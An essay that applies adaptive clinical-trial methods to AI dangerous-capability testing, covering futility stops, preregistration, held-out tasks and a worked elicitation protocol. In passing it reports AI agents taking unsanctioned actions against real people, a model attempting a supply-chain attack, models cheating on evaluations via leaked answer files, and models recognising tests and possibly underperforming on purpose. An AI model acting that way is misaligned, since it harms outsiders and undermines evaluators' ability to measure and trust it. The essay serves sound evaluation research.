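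The committee's job is to apply the plan, and FDA does not want committee members searching the results for new things to change. The committee should include a statistician who understands the adaptation method. FDA also allows a separate committee for adaptations, so the monitoring committee can concentrate on patient safety.

The committee normally passes on a recommendation without the numbers behind it. But if it recommends stopping early, ICH accepts that it may give the company the key results it needs to decide. The details of the rule can go in a confidential appendix, as with changes to the sample size.

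FDA also asks for a data access plan that sets out who will analyse and see the interim results, how the company will control access and make decisions, and what it will tell others afterwards. The committee keeps minutes of what it reviewed and decided. If a company wants some of its own staff to see unblinded results, ICH expects a compelling reason and a detailed record of who saw what. Regulators can use these records after the trial to judge whether a leak could have influenced it.

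Independent oversight and confidential results did not protect the aducanumab trials from a poor rule. A committee with both safeguards can still apply a calculation whose assumptions have failed.

### Giving up on a model too early

The mistakes in EMERGE and ENGAGE could also happen in a capability test. A team that stops improving its prompts and tools because a model keeps failing has made the equivalent of a futility stop. If the model had the ability, the result is a false negative.

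Suppose the capability threshold is a 30% pass rate on 100 development tasks. The model scores 8% after the first week of elicitation, 10% after the second and 11% after the third. If that trend continues, the model will not come close to the threshold in the two weeks that remain. But elicitation often improves in jumps, and fixing one broken tool might add fifteen points. In that case, the recent trend would be as poor a guide to the final score as the early aducanumab patients were to the later results.

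The testers could instead estimate how high the score would go if they fixed every failure that looks fixable. If 25 of the 89 failures came from tool crashes, refusals or an exhausted token budget, the score could reach 36%, so they should continue. If only ten did, the limit would be 21%, and stopping would be easier to defend. This estimate depends on diagnosing the failures correctly, and fixing one fault may reveal another, but it is still a better basis for stopping than a week without improvement.

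Averages can mislead testers too. If two weeks of work raise the score on web attacks from 10% to 26% and leave network intrusion at zero, the average gain is eight points. A rule that required an average gain of ten points would end the work while the web attack score was close to the threshold. Each family of tasks that matters for the safety decision therefore needs its own check. If the testers adopt a much better scaffold midway, failures with the old one should no longer count towards the decision to stop.

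The consequences of stopping also differ. A drug normally stays off the market when a company stops its trial for futility, but a developer may take the end of testing for a dangerous ability as permission to release the model. Testers who stop trying to elicit the ability should therefore report only that they did not find it within a stated amount of work. Their rule should also let them continue after meeting the stopping criteria, but not stop before meeting them.

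### What testers can keep separate

Full concealment is impossible in AI testing because the people improving a scaffold have to see the model's failures, but a developer can still keep three things separate from the daily work.

The held-out score is the easiest to withhold. Someone outside the elicitation team, or an automated system, can run the frozen scaffold on the test set and keep the result from the team until the work is over. The software can record everyone who opens the test tasks or the scores, so an access log is easier to keep than in a hospital trial. The team would still know its development scores, so it would have a rough idea of the final result.

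The developer can also let a small group that does no elicitation decide when to stop. The group would see the development scores, the hours spent and the list of unsolved failures. The elicitation team could ask the group for more time but could not end the work itself. At least one member of the group needs to understand elicitation well enough to notice when the stopping rule no longer makes sense. If the group also sees held-out scores, its messages could reveal information about them. For example, a team told to continue after every check until the model passes the threshold will learn when it passed. The group could avoid this by basing its messages only on information the team already has.

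Pay is harder to separate. An employee with shares in the developer, or a bonus tied to the launch date, gains from an early stop and a low score. An outside firm that hopes for another contract may feel the same pressure. Paying the deciding group by the hour would remove the direct reward for a low score. It might encourage the group to continue testing too long, but that mainly wastes money, whereas stopping too soon can leave a dangerous ability undiscovered. Under any fee arrangement, an outside group would still depend on the developer for access to its next model.

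## Registered plans in AI research so far

Some AI researchers already register their plans before an experiment, mostly in studies of how models behave rather than what they can do. The practice spread in psychology after many findings failed to hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. In one large project, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites these figures in arguing that AI researchers should adopt preregistration before their own field has a replication crisis.

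Vaccaro focuses on experiments that treat language models as participants, for example by having them play economic games or judge moral dilemmas. In studies of people, the cost of recruiting participants limits how many versions of an experiment a researcher can try. With a language model, another version may take seconds and cost pennies, and the researcher does not have to mention the versions that failed.

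### What Vaccaro's template fixes in advance

Researchers who use Vaccaro's template write down the following before they collect data:

- the exact version of the model and the date of access, since a provider can change a model without changing its name
- the full text of every prompt
- the settings, including the randomness of the answers, the token limit and the number of retries
- the main outcome, the statistical test and the result that will count as support
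- the treatment of refusals and unreadable answers
- the version and prompt of any AI model that grades the answers

Even the rule for scoring refusals can change a result. Suppose a model passes 30 of 100 tasks and refuses 20. Its score is 30% if refusals count as failures, but 37.5% if the tester leaves them out. A tester who chooses between these rules after seeing the scores can put the model on either side of a 35% threshold.

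Researchers also have to disclose how many versions of the prompt they tried in pilot work, which models they tested, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Trying fifteen prompts before registering one isn't necessarily wrong, but readers need to know about it. Fresh data would give an unbiased result for the chosen prompt, as a held-out test set does for a scaffold. But the researcher may have picked that prompt because it produced the expected behaviour, so the result might not hold for the other fourteen.

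To show why registering a plan matters, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. The experiment combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the true answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 combinations. On Vaccaro's scale, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The results ranged from below zero to above 1, so a researcher who reported only a few selected combinations could have supported almost any conclusion.

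That range somewhat overstates the problem. Changing the outlier rule only changes the analysis, but changing the model or the question changes what the experiment measures, and some models may really be more prone to anchoring than others. Vaccaro describes the exercise as an illustration and takes no position on whether the effect is real.

Horton and colleagues have questioned the value of preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost is a reason to register, because it makes it easier to keep searching for a favourable result. This reply is stronger for tests of dangerous abilities, because outsiders usually can't rerun them. They may lack the tasks, the scaffold or sufficient access to the model.

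A researcher could also run every test first and then register the version that worked. Vaccaro answers that disclosing pilot work creates a record, which makes lying riskier. Unless someone can check that record, however, its accuracy depends on the researcher's honesty. A company that runs a model on its own servers will usually have logs of the calls to it, which could show whether testing began before the registration date. But a developer testing its own model controls those logs, so an outside auditor would need access to them.

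### Rules for changing the plan

Vaccaro's template includes an option for studies that change as they go, which is close to a direct proposal for adaptive designs in AI research. Researchers can register a first stage together with rules for adapting what follows, as in adaptive clinical trials. In Vaccaro's example, they lengthen the context by 500 tokens if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and switch to harder questions from a backup set if it is above 90%.

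Vaccaro wrote this short proposal for behavioural experiments, not capability tests. It does not cover how to correct the error rate if the pilot data also count towards the final result, or how to simulate the rules before using them. Simulation would be useful even for this simple example, where a model with a true accuracy of 25% has about a 23% chance of scoring below 20% on 20 pilot tasks and triggering an unnecessary change.

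In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a different kind of flexibility for AI evaluations in general. Evaluators set their goals, design the evaluation, write a plan and register it before going further. They may return to an earlier stage if they learn something that makes the plan unsuitable, but they must document and justify the deviation. Carro and colleagues cite the registration of clinical trials as a precedent and wrote the protocol mainly for small and medium-sized teams.

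A record of deviations is less informative than an adaptation rule. If testers raise a token budget after a low score, readers can learn from the record what changed and why, but not what the testers would have done after a high score. A record is still much better than nothing, and it is the only option for changes that nobody foresaw.

### A registered test of competing AI agents

*Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026), published in July, shows how these ideas work in practice. Qian, an independent researcher, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to test two theories about groups of AI agents. The project cost $138.76. Qian stored the plans, code and results in a public repository, where each commit (a saved change) shows what the files contained at that point.

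In the first part, agents received clues about which of several possible states of a small simulated world was the true one, and reported a probability for each state. Their bets went into a shared pool, which the winners divided. According to the theory, better-informed agents should grow richer by exactly the amount of their advantage:

$$G_a - G_b = I_a - I_b$$

Here G is the average growth rate of an agent's wealth (on a logarithmic scale), and I is the information in its reported probabilities. Both are measured in nats; learning the result of a coin toss gives about 0.69 nats. The plan allowed the two sides of the equation to differ by up to 0.05 nats. The largest difference was 0.046, so the prediction narrowly passed. Qian points out that the equation is always true for agents that calculate probabilities perfectly and bet accordingly. The test therefore largely checked how well the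 model handled probabilities.

In the second part, 20 agents repeatedly chose among 16 positions. One reward was highest at position 12, and a separate bonus drew them to position 0. The theory predicted that the agents' average position would respond smoothly to changes in the reward and bonus, but it applied only if the agents stayed spread out. Qian's plan required a variance of at least 5.31 in at least six of the nine combinations of reward and bonus. In all 72 runs the agents bunched together, and the variance never exceeded 4.85, so none of the combinations qualified.

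The plan set out three possible verdicts:

1. Pass, if the main predictions in both parts were correct.
2. Clean negative, if the agents responded to the test but the results clearly missed the predictions.
3. Cannot answer, in every other case.

The whole experiment therefore received the verdict "cannot answer", even though the first part had met all its main criteria. The abstract presents the first part as a confirmation and the second as a negative result, while an appendix gives the registered verdict for both together. Capability testers would also benefit from having "cannot answer" as a third verdict. If half the attempts at a task fail because a tool crashes, a tester whose plan allows only "has the ability" or "lacks the ability" is likely to report a false negative.

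### A cheap check before the main runs

Before registering the full plan, Qian registered and ran a small capability gate, which cost $8.76, to test whether the agents could do the basic task. Two earlier attempts with a much smaller model had failed, one of them because the agents scattered almost at random. This time, in all four runs, all 12 agents moved to position 0 when only the bonus was on offer, and to position 12 or next to it when only the other reward was.

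A capability tester could use the same kind of gate to check that a scaffold works on easy tasks before counting failures on hard ones. The gate has to test the conditions that the main experiment depends on. Qian's gate confirmed that the agents responded to payments, but not that they would stay spread out, which the second theory required. All 12 agents ended up in the same place in the gate runs when only the bonus was available, which was an early sign of the problem. A futility rule based on the spread of the agents could have ended the second part after a few runs.

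### Which amendments a rule could have foreseen

Qian amended the plans three times and published each change before the runs it affected.

| Amendment | Timing | What changed | Could a rule have covered it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Before any runs of the gate | Qian dropped the setting for randomness, because the provider no longer accepted it | Yes: leave out any setting the provider rejects, and record it |
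| Second | After the gate, before the main runs | Qian corrected a formula that made one prediction impossible, and replaced a market where equally informed agents left no ranking to predict | No, but a simulation with perfect agents would have exposed both errors |
| Third | After a first attempt at part one | Qian raised a token limit, rewrote a contradictory prompt and fixed analysis code that ignored a registered check | Only the token limit |

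The token limit caused the most damage. In one betting market, agents often used up their 600 tokens on reasoning before answering, and the software could read only 36% of their bets. It replaced the rest with bets spread evenly over every outcome, and these replacements largely determined who became rich. Qian raised the limit to 900 tokens, told the agents to give the answer first, and allowed one retry. After that, the software could read every bet.

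The plan could easily have included a rule for this, for example that if more than 10% of answers were unreadable, Qian would raise the limit by half and repeat every affected run once. This rule depends on the format of the answers, not on who is winning. It resembles the earlier suggestion that capability testers raise a token budget when too many attempts use it up.

Qian describes all three amendments as blind to the outcomes. The first two were, but Qian wrote the third after a first attempt had produced data, so it was blind only to the results of the repeat. This matters because researchers tend to look harder for faults when they dislike a result. Qian reduced this risk by using registered checks to identify the faulty parts and by keeping the results of the parts that passed. A capability tester who reruns failed tasks after finding a bug should likewise define in advance what counts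 as a bug, and should check the successful tasks for bugs too.

Qian discovered a gap in the plan only at the end. The plan was to compare the effects of changing the two payments, using a margin of error defined by the combinations that qualified as spread out. None qualified, so the margin was undefined, and Qian reported the comparison as inconclusive instead of inventing a new margin. The analysis code had already passed a check on mock data, but that check missed the gap. Before registering a plan, testers could test their rules on the most awkward results they can think of, such as a score of zero on every task, a perfect score or no readable answers, and make sure that each leads to a defined decision.

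Public commits make it hard to change a plan unnoticed. Qian also published the model's stored answers, so anyone can repeat the analysis. Commits are weaker evidence of timing, because whoever makes a commit can set its date, and the order of the commits cannot show that nobody ran the experiment privately beforehand. An independent registry would provide reliable dates, but it could not rule out an earlier private run either.

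### Rules before testing and disclosure afterwards

Guidance for AI evaluators covers what to decide before a test and what to disclose after it, in varying proportions. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) summarises a checklist for the institute's own staff. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, released *Best Practice* for outside evaluators. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), sets a standard for the reports that developers publish about chemical and biological risks.

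| Guidance | Before testing | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Evaluators choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study and keep the test data separate | They share positive and negative results in a common format |
| International Network | They define their aim and the ability they want to measure, and divide the tasks into separate sets | They keep a record of each change to the elicitation, the reason and the effect |
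| McCaslin and colleagues | No requirement | Developers report the model version, elicitation methods, uncertainty and conclusions |
| Carro and colleagues | Evaluators register their goals, design and plan | They report and justify deviations |

AISI's checklist comes closest to setting rules for elicitation. A baseline score from a simple set-up shows how much the extra elicitation work has added. Stating the type of analysis beforehand limits how far a tester can change the result. For example, a model that succeeds in 10% of attempts will solve a task at least once in ten attempts about 65% of the time, so a tester could report either figure from the same runs. The institute treats the more creative parts of elicitation as evolving norms rather than fixed rules. That seems right, because fixing every prompt in advance could lose much of the benefit of elicitation. AISI reports that good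 elicitation can improve performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power.

As described in the summary, the checklist is an internal standard. It probably makes AISI's own experiments more consistent, but it gives outsiders less assurance than a plan with a public date would.

The International Network gives the most detailed advice on keeping data separate. It suggests using a handful of tasks for first experiments, 70% to 80% for tuning the elicitation, and 20% to 30% for the final score. With 200 tasks, the final set would have 40 to 60. If the model passed 30% of those, the margin of error would be about 12 to 14 percentage points either way, which is too wide for a decision near a capability threshold. The network says the percentages are a rule of thumb and the number of tasks usually matters more than the share. A safety evaluator might first work out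 how many final tasks the decision requires, then use the rest for tuning.

The same guidance defines preregistration in its glossary and calls it best practice for AI evaluations. Evaluators would document, review and approve both the experiments and a draft report before they start work with the model. Drafting the report first helps evaluators find gaps in the decision rules, because they can't complete the sentences that depend on the missing rules. The guidance's main steps are less demanding than this best practice. When evaluators find a bug, they decide whether it justifies rerunning part of the test and record what they did. METR's 2024 guidelines leave testers a similar choice. The guidance covers automated tests of models and leaves most problems specific to agents, such as the design of scaffolds, to other guidance.

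McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM concerns the quality of reporting, not of the test itself. A developer that used one weak prompt could satisfy the elicitation item by describing the prompt accurately. Two items do concern decisions made before the test. Developers should state which results would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong. They should also say whether they preregistered the second of these. Readers can then tell whether a developer set a 30% threshold before testing or after the model scored 28%.

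Some details of these tests could help someone make a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers withhold such details from publication, give them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that party. The same arrangement would work for a registered plan. The institute could hold the full version and confirm its date, much as trial designers can put an adaptation rule in a confidential appendix to keep it from investigators.

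### Who should bear the work of registering

Current reports of AI tests are so incomplete that there would often be little to compare with a registered plan. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, the public record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format or the token limit. Where both a developer and an outside group had reported on the same test, the developers' results were less complete.

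Reuel and colleagues built their system to gather information that evaluators have already published, because earlier checklists created extra work and few people adopted them. They leave it to separate preregistration systems to handle advance commitments, pilot runs and changes made during a test. This is practical for a database covering thousands of models, most of which pose no serious danger, but it means the system cannot by itself show whether a tester changed the method to get a better score.

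Vaccaro accepts that planning takes time and that researchers may sometimes have to report an analysis they later consider inferior. A company comparing chatbots for customer service may reasonably decide that a full plan isn't worth the effort. For a test that could lead to the release of a dangerous model, a few days of planning is a small burden, unless the testers have less than a week with the model. Those testers would need to write most of the plan before they get access, as the network's definition of preregistration already implies.

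A separate project, Evals-Consensus, has tried to find evaluation practices that experts agree on. It used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers several rounds of questions and sees a summary of the group's views between rounds. The organisers effectively preregistered the process, according to the AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). They also held a public consultation, then issued their first guidance with a statement signed by people and organisations worldwide. The AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) says the guidance recommends shared practices for building, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. Such broad agreement could make basic records routine, but a panel seeking wide support has reason to avoid its members' most demanding proposals.

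### Randomised trials of people using AI

The AI studies most like clinical trials are human uplift studies, which test how much a model helps people do something. Some have found that access to AI does not improve people's performance. Organisers typically assign participants at random to work either with the model or with ordinary tools such as a search engine. Anthropic, for example, ran a controlled trial of whether its Claude 4 models would help people plan to acquire biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues mention this trial as a kind of test that could be valuable, but may be less so if outsiders cannot examine the method.

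If the overall success rate differs from what the researchers expected, they can use pooled results to adjust the size of the study, as the eliprodil team did. They can also keep interim results secret more easily than a team working on elicitation. Staff who recruit participants and supervise sessions don't need to know the scores, so an independent committee could apply a stopping rule as it would in a drug trial. Participants will know whether they have the model, and those without it may try less hard, but graders can assess the work without knowing who had access.

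RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* covers uplift studies and benchmark tests, from design to documentation. According to McCaslin and colleagues, its suggestions include preregistering the analysis and stating the compute budget.

A provider may update or withdraw an AI model during a study, whereas a drug stays the same throughout a trial. Suppose the old version raises the success rate by 5 points and its replacement raises it by 25. If half the participants used each, the study would report an average gain of about 15 points, which matches neither version's effect. As in STAMPEDE, the researchers should compare each version only with the controls who joined while it was in use.

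A registered plan could include a rule for model changes during a study. The researchers would first ask the provider to keep the original version available. If the provider withdrew it, they would close the first stage, start a second with new participants and report the two versions separately. Each estimate would be less precise than one from a full study. If the stages were equal in size, its standard error would be about 1.4 times as large. A combination test could still use all the data to show that at least one version helped.

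Uplift trials measure something narrower than capability tests do. If beginners with a day's training gain nothing from a model, the model may be weak, or the beginners may not have known what to ask it. An experienced attacker with a better scaffold and a larger token budget could get much more out of the same model, but finding out still requires elicitation.

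## A worked elicitation protocol, and where the trial model fits or fails

This protocol is an illustration, and a real one would need its own numbers. Suppose a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards once a model can solve 20% of one type of hacking task unaided. The testers have 250 such tasks, all written independently. They use 100 as a development set and hold back the other 150 for a single final run.

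### Presuming that the model meets the threshold

The null hypothesis is that the model's true pass rate is at least 20%. The testers have to disprove this, and if they can't, the developer adds the safeguards. They need a cut-off c that a model at exactly 20% would rarely fall to by bad luck:

$$P(X \leq c) = \sum_{k=0}^{c} \binom{150}{k}\, 0.2^k\, 0.8^{150-k} \leq 0.025$$

The probability of passing 20 or fewer tasks is 0.0224, and the probability of passing 21 or fewer is 0.0372, so the cut-off is 20. If the model passes 20 or fewer, the testers conclude that it is below the threshold. If it passes 21 or more, they report that they could not rule out the ability.

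Under the usual null hypothesis, testers would presume that the model's pass rate is below 20% and would need 41 passes to reject that. A model with a true pass rate of 25% would then avoid the safeguards about 72% of the time. If the null hypothesis were reversed, it would avoid them about 0.03% of the time.

| True pass rate of the tested set-up | Chance that the testers conclude "below threshold" |
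|---|---|
| 5% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 93% |
| 12% | 74% |
| 15% | 33% |
| 18% | 8% |
| 20% | 2.2% |
| 25% | 0.03% |

The drawback is that the test fails to clear many models that are below the threshold. At a true rate of 15%, two models in three would get safeguards that the policy does not require. To clear such a model 80% of the time, the testers would need about 470 tasks. With 16 tasks or fewer, they could never clear any model, because even a score of zero would be too little evidence. A developer hoping for a low score therefore has a reason to pay for a larger test, as with the confidence-interval trigger for fine-tuning.

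*AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about Australian clinical policy, set a similar rule before running any model, with a threshold of 90% accuracy. It compares the whole confidence interval with the threshold, so that one question can't decide the result. If the interval crosses the threshold, it adds more questions instead of announcing a verdict. That is sensible, but a safety test that did the same would be looking at the data a second time and would need a correction like those used in heart failure trials. The illustrative protocol avoids the need for a correction by allowing only one look.

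### The written rules

The testers register the following rules before the first scored run.

1. **Quantity to estimate.** This is the share of tasks of this type that the model solves in one attempt, using the frozen set-up. Refusals count as failures. If someone suspects that the model cheated, the pass still counts.
2. **Token budget.** Attempts start with 5 million tokens. If more than five of the 100 development attempts run out, the limit rises to 20 million, and then to 50 million.
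3. **Scaffold repairs.** Someone who does not work on the scaffold sorts the failures by cause. If crashes, misread instructions and similar faults account for at least five failures, the team repairs the most common fault and reruns all 100 tasks.
4. **Fine-tuning.** Every model gets one small fine-tuning run. It gets two larger ones if it passes at least 12 development tasks or refuses more than five. Twelve is the lowest score with an exact 95% interval that includes 20%.
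5. **Ceiling.** The team may spend up to 400 staff hours, six repairs and $50,000 of computing. It can't stop earlier while any of the previous three rules still calls for a change.
6. **Final run.** The team freezes the set-up, and an outside institute runs it once on the 150 held-back tasks.
7. **Departures.** The team logs what it planned, what it did instead and why.
8. **Safety stop.** All testing halts if the model acts outside the test network.

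The last rule resembles the monitoring committee's duty to protect patients, although here the people at risk are outsiders. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Its later analysis examined why a model called Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they rely on. A larger token budget or extra training could make such an incident worse, so a team that follows rules 2 to 4 needs a stopping rule that does not depend on the score.

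*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) went further, locking its predictions, pass criteria, exact prompts and grading scripts in one file before collecting any data. That file stays unchanged even if a flaw turns up later. An elicitation team can lock its rules and grading scripts at the start but not its prompts, which it hasn't written yet. It could lock the prompts in a second file just before the final run.

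*IatroBench* (2026) is a useful model for the log. This benchmark, which measures what language models leave out of medical answers, includes a table of each registered analysis, the analysis as run and any deviation. One entry covers an adaptation rule under which the researchers would revise a grading prompt if its scores agreed too little with those of physicians. They disclose that they never checked the agreement. Without that entry, a reader would probably assume that the prompt had passed. Software can keep part of such a log automatically. For example, AISI's stopping tool records each decision to stop and the reason.

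### One imagined model

The table follows an invented model through the development stage.

| Set-up | Passes out of 100 | What the testers find | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | 5 | 22 attempts run out of tokens | Raise the budget |
| 20 million tokens | 8 | Nine attempts run out | Raise the budget again |
| 50 million tokens | 9 | Four run out; a frozen command line causes 11 failures and a misread answer format causes six | Repair the command line |
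| After the first repair | 12 | The answer format still causes six failures | Rewrite the instructions |
| After the second repair | 13 | Two repairable failures and three refusals | Fine-tune, including the larger runs |
| Three fine-tuned versions | 12, 14 and 15 | No trigger applies to the best version | Freeze the best version |

The team has used 210 hours and $18,000. The institute runs the held-back tasks on the frozen version, which passes 19 of 150, or 12.7%. A model with a true rate of 20% would score that low only about 1.3% of the time, so the testers conclude this model is below the threshold. The 95% interval runs from about 8% to 19%.

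In two of the 19 passes, the model found a file of answers that the task designers had left behind by mistake. Such problems are common. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Removing the two passes would lower the score to 17 and leave the conclusion unchanged, but if the model had passed 22 tasks, removing two would have changed the conclusion. A developer that wants a low score would be tempted to look for cheating among the passes, so the first rule counts disputed passes.

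### Why changes on the development set leave the error rate alone

The team tried eight set-ups and chose the last partly because it scored well. That affects the development score but not the error rate of the final test. Let p_s be the true pass rate of a set-up s. If every set-up that the team might freeze has a true rate of at least 20%, the chance of wrongly clearing the model is

$$\sum_s P(\text{team freezes } s) \times P(X \leq 20 \mid p_s) \leq 0.0224$$

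Each of the second probabilities is at most 0.0224, so their weighted average is too, however the team chose its set-up. If a set-up is truly below 20%, freezing it produces a correct statement about that set-up. The rules on tokens, repairs and fine-tuning therefore serve to make the team more likely to freeze a good set-up, and do not control chance errors in the final test.

*When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026), a study of rules for when a language model should stop computing, makes a related distinction. Its researchers adopted one analysis rule after a favoured method had done well under it on development data. They note that the sealed test confirmed the finding on new data but did not show that they had chosen the rule without knowing the development results. An elicitation team needs only the confirmation on new data.

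It still needs the sealed test. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how language models describe themselves, researchers fixed their claims after the last development run and before scoring any test predictions. Several claims held, but one failed because an effect expected to be concentrated in two groups of tests, at +0.21 and +0.17, came out at −0.11 and +0.03. The researchers had also written replacement text in advance for each way a claim could fail.

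The 2.2% figure holds only if the tasks are independent and the team runs the final test once. If the 150 tasks were really 30 groups of five close variants, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the score would vary about one and a half times as much, and a model at the threshold would score below the cut-off roughly 10% of the time. If a developer tried ten set-ups, each with a true rate of exactly 20% and its own fresh test set, and reported only the lowest score, it would wrongly clear the model about 20% of the time.

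### What "below threshold" covers

A safety policy is usually concerned with the best performance that anyone could get within some budget B, not with one set-up:

$$\theta(B) = \max_{s \text{ within budget } B} p_s$$

The final run tests p_s for the frozen set-up. If the set-up is within the budget, p_s can't be higher than θ(B), but it can be lower, so showing that p_s is below 20% doesn't show that θ(B) is also below 20%. The team can say that the model solves fewer than 20% of such tasks with the set-up the team found in 210 hours. To make a claim about the model itself, the developer also needs evidence that this amount of work usually brings out most of a model's ability.

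This is a harder version of a familiar problem with estimands. In the HPV vaccine trial, Merck wanted to sell the vaccine at the chosen dose, so a result for that dose answered the question. The testers' scaffold only stands in for whatever an attacker might build, so a result for that scaffold answers the question only indirectly.

### Simulating weak elicitation

Simulation can show how much depends on the quality of the elicitation. ICH wants companies to simulate the plausible range of assumptions and include a benchmark, such as a non-adaptive design. It says that estimating the Type I error precisely may take 100,000 or more repetitions. With only 1,000, an estimate of 2.5% would have a standard error of half a percentage point.

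A hypothetical model initially solves 6% of the tasks. Three obstacles hold it back: a small token budget, a faulty tool, and a bad habit that only fine-tuning can correct. Removing each one adds eight percentage points, so the model would solve 30% with all three removed. For each simulated evaluation, the program randomly selects which obstacles the testers remove, then draws 150 results at the resulting pass rate. This example is simple enough to calculate without a simulation.

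| Chance of removing each obstacle | Average final pass rate | Chance of a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no elicitation) | 6% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 13% | 55% |
| 50% | 18% | 30% |
| 70% | 23% | 12% |
| 90% | 28% | 1.5% |

Here a false negative means the testers conclude "below threshold" about a model that could reach 30%. The benchmark in the top row, a fixed test with the starting set-up, would almost always miss the ability. Even testers who remove each obstacle 70% of the time would miss it in about one evaluation in eight, although the final test's error rate is only 2.2%. Adding more test tasks would measure the model's performance under a poor set-up more precisely, but would not remove the obstacles.

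The first column is the weak point, because nobody knows how often a team succeeds. Experimenters could estimate this by running the procedure on password-locked models, whose hidden abilities they know. If it recovered the ability in 17 of 20 cases, the 95% interval for its success rate would run from 62% to 97%. In this example, the chance of a false negative would then be between about 0.2% and 18%. Locks trained into a model may also be easier or harder to remove than the obstacles in a new one. ICH expects extra justification for designs that depend heavily on simulation, since no simulation can cover every possible configuration. An elicitation plan would depend on simulation more heavily than most trials do.

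Simulation is still useful for comparing rules. Suppose a model's true pass rate is 14% when the team decides whether to do the larger fine-tuning runs. If the team skips those runs whenever a model passes fewer than 12 of the 100 development tasks, it has a 24% chance of skipping them for this model. Lowering the trigger to eight passes would reduce that chance to about 2%, but would also mean more fine-tuning on weak models. That looks like a good trade, and the team should make the change before registering the plan.

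### What the trials and the protocol have in common

The adaptive trials described in earlier sections changed very different things, but their rules have a similar structure.

| Case | Named options | Trigger | Maximum | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARADIGM-HF | Stop or continue | One-sided p-value below 0.0001 or 0.001 | 2,410 expected primary events | Strict boundaries on the same patients' data |
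| HPV vaccine | Three doses | Antibody and safety results | One dose goes forward | About 13,000 new women |
| TAPPAS | Four zones | Conditional power | 340 patients | A test combining both stages |
| STAMPEDE | Keep or drop each drug | Hazard ratio cut-offs | 400 deaths in the control group | A final test of survival |
| Aducanumab | Stop or continue | Conditional power below 20% | 535 patients per group | None after a futility stop |
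| Illustrative protocol | Tokens, repairs, fine-tuning | Counts from 100 development tasks | 50 million tokens, 400 hours | 150 held-back tasks |

The aducanumab trials had options, a trigger and a maximum, and they still went wrong because nobody checked the assumptions behind the trigger. The same could happen to the illustrative protocol. If a new kind of model fails in ways that the person sorting the failures has never seen, that person will count too few faults as repairable and the team will stop early.

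Confirmation on separate data is the easiest feature for AI testers to copy. A drug company has to recruit thousands more patients, whereas a model's weights stay the same and a task costs little to run. AISI paid an average of $10 per attempt at 50 million tokens. At that rate, the 150 final attempts would cost about $1,500, though writing good tasks is likely to cost much more.

ICH is less strict about exploratory trials than about confirmatory ones, and the distinction fits AI testing well. The protocol of an exploratory trial may describe general principles for adapting instead of exact rules, because a separate trial will usually confirm the findings. For example, researchers gradually raising a dose can take unexpected side effects into account. The development stage of an AI evaluation is like an exploratory trial, and the final run is like a confirmatory one. On this view, requiring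 a precise rule for every prompt during development would be a mistake. But ICH also warns that choosing a bad dose early can have serious consequences for everything that follows, and the same is true of a bad scaffold, so the protocol still has triggers for the most common faults.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A company testing three doses of a vaccine can list all its options, but nobody can list every prompt, tool and training set that might help a model. The AI Security Institute describes elicitation as "part science, part craft". The statistical corrections for choosing among doses therefore apply to elicitation only after a team has frozen a shortlist, when most of the elicitation is over.

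Unlike patients, test tasks also get reused from one trial to the next. In *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, Li (2026) evaluated two versions of a model on the same test set, and three of the second version's design choices drew on the first version's test results. Li disclosed each of these choices in an amendment before the second run, so readers can at least judge how much the reuse mattered. Ideally, the 150 tasks in the protocol should be used to test only one model and then join the development set.

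Tasks can leak as well. *AusClinBench* published 30 questions and withheld 112 because later models train on whatever is public. Training on the public questions should raise accuracy on them, but pooled accuracy has so far been lower on those (68.3%) than on the hidden ones (72.0%). The paper notes that this comparison is not a proper test for leaks. In the illustrative protocol, a model that has memorised some solutions will score too high, which errs on the side of caution. It would be worse if a developer knew the tasks and trained its model to fail them, which is a reason for an outside institute to hold the final tasks.

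Unlike a drug, a model might behave differently because it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment). Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who a human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. A model that recognises a test could underperform on both the development tasks and the final ones, so holding tasks back does not protect against this. The small fine-tuning run in rule 4 offers some protection, because training has recovered deliberately hidden abilities in experiments.

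Adaptive designs also take longer to prepare, which FDA lists among their drawbacks. A drug company can usually accept a delay of some months, but AISI notes that AI evaluations are getting longer while rapid release cycles leave less time to run them. A team of ten could use up the protocol's 400 hours in one working week, but outside testers have sometimes had less time than that. Reusing the rules and software from one model to the next would save time, though the rules should carry over better than the scaffold. AISI reports that elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models, and it found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

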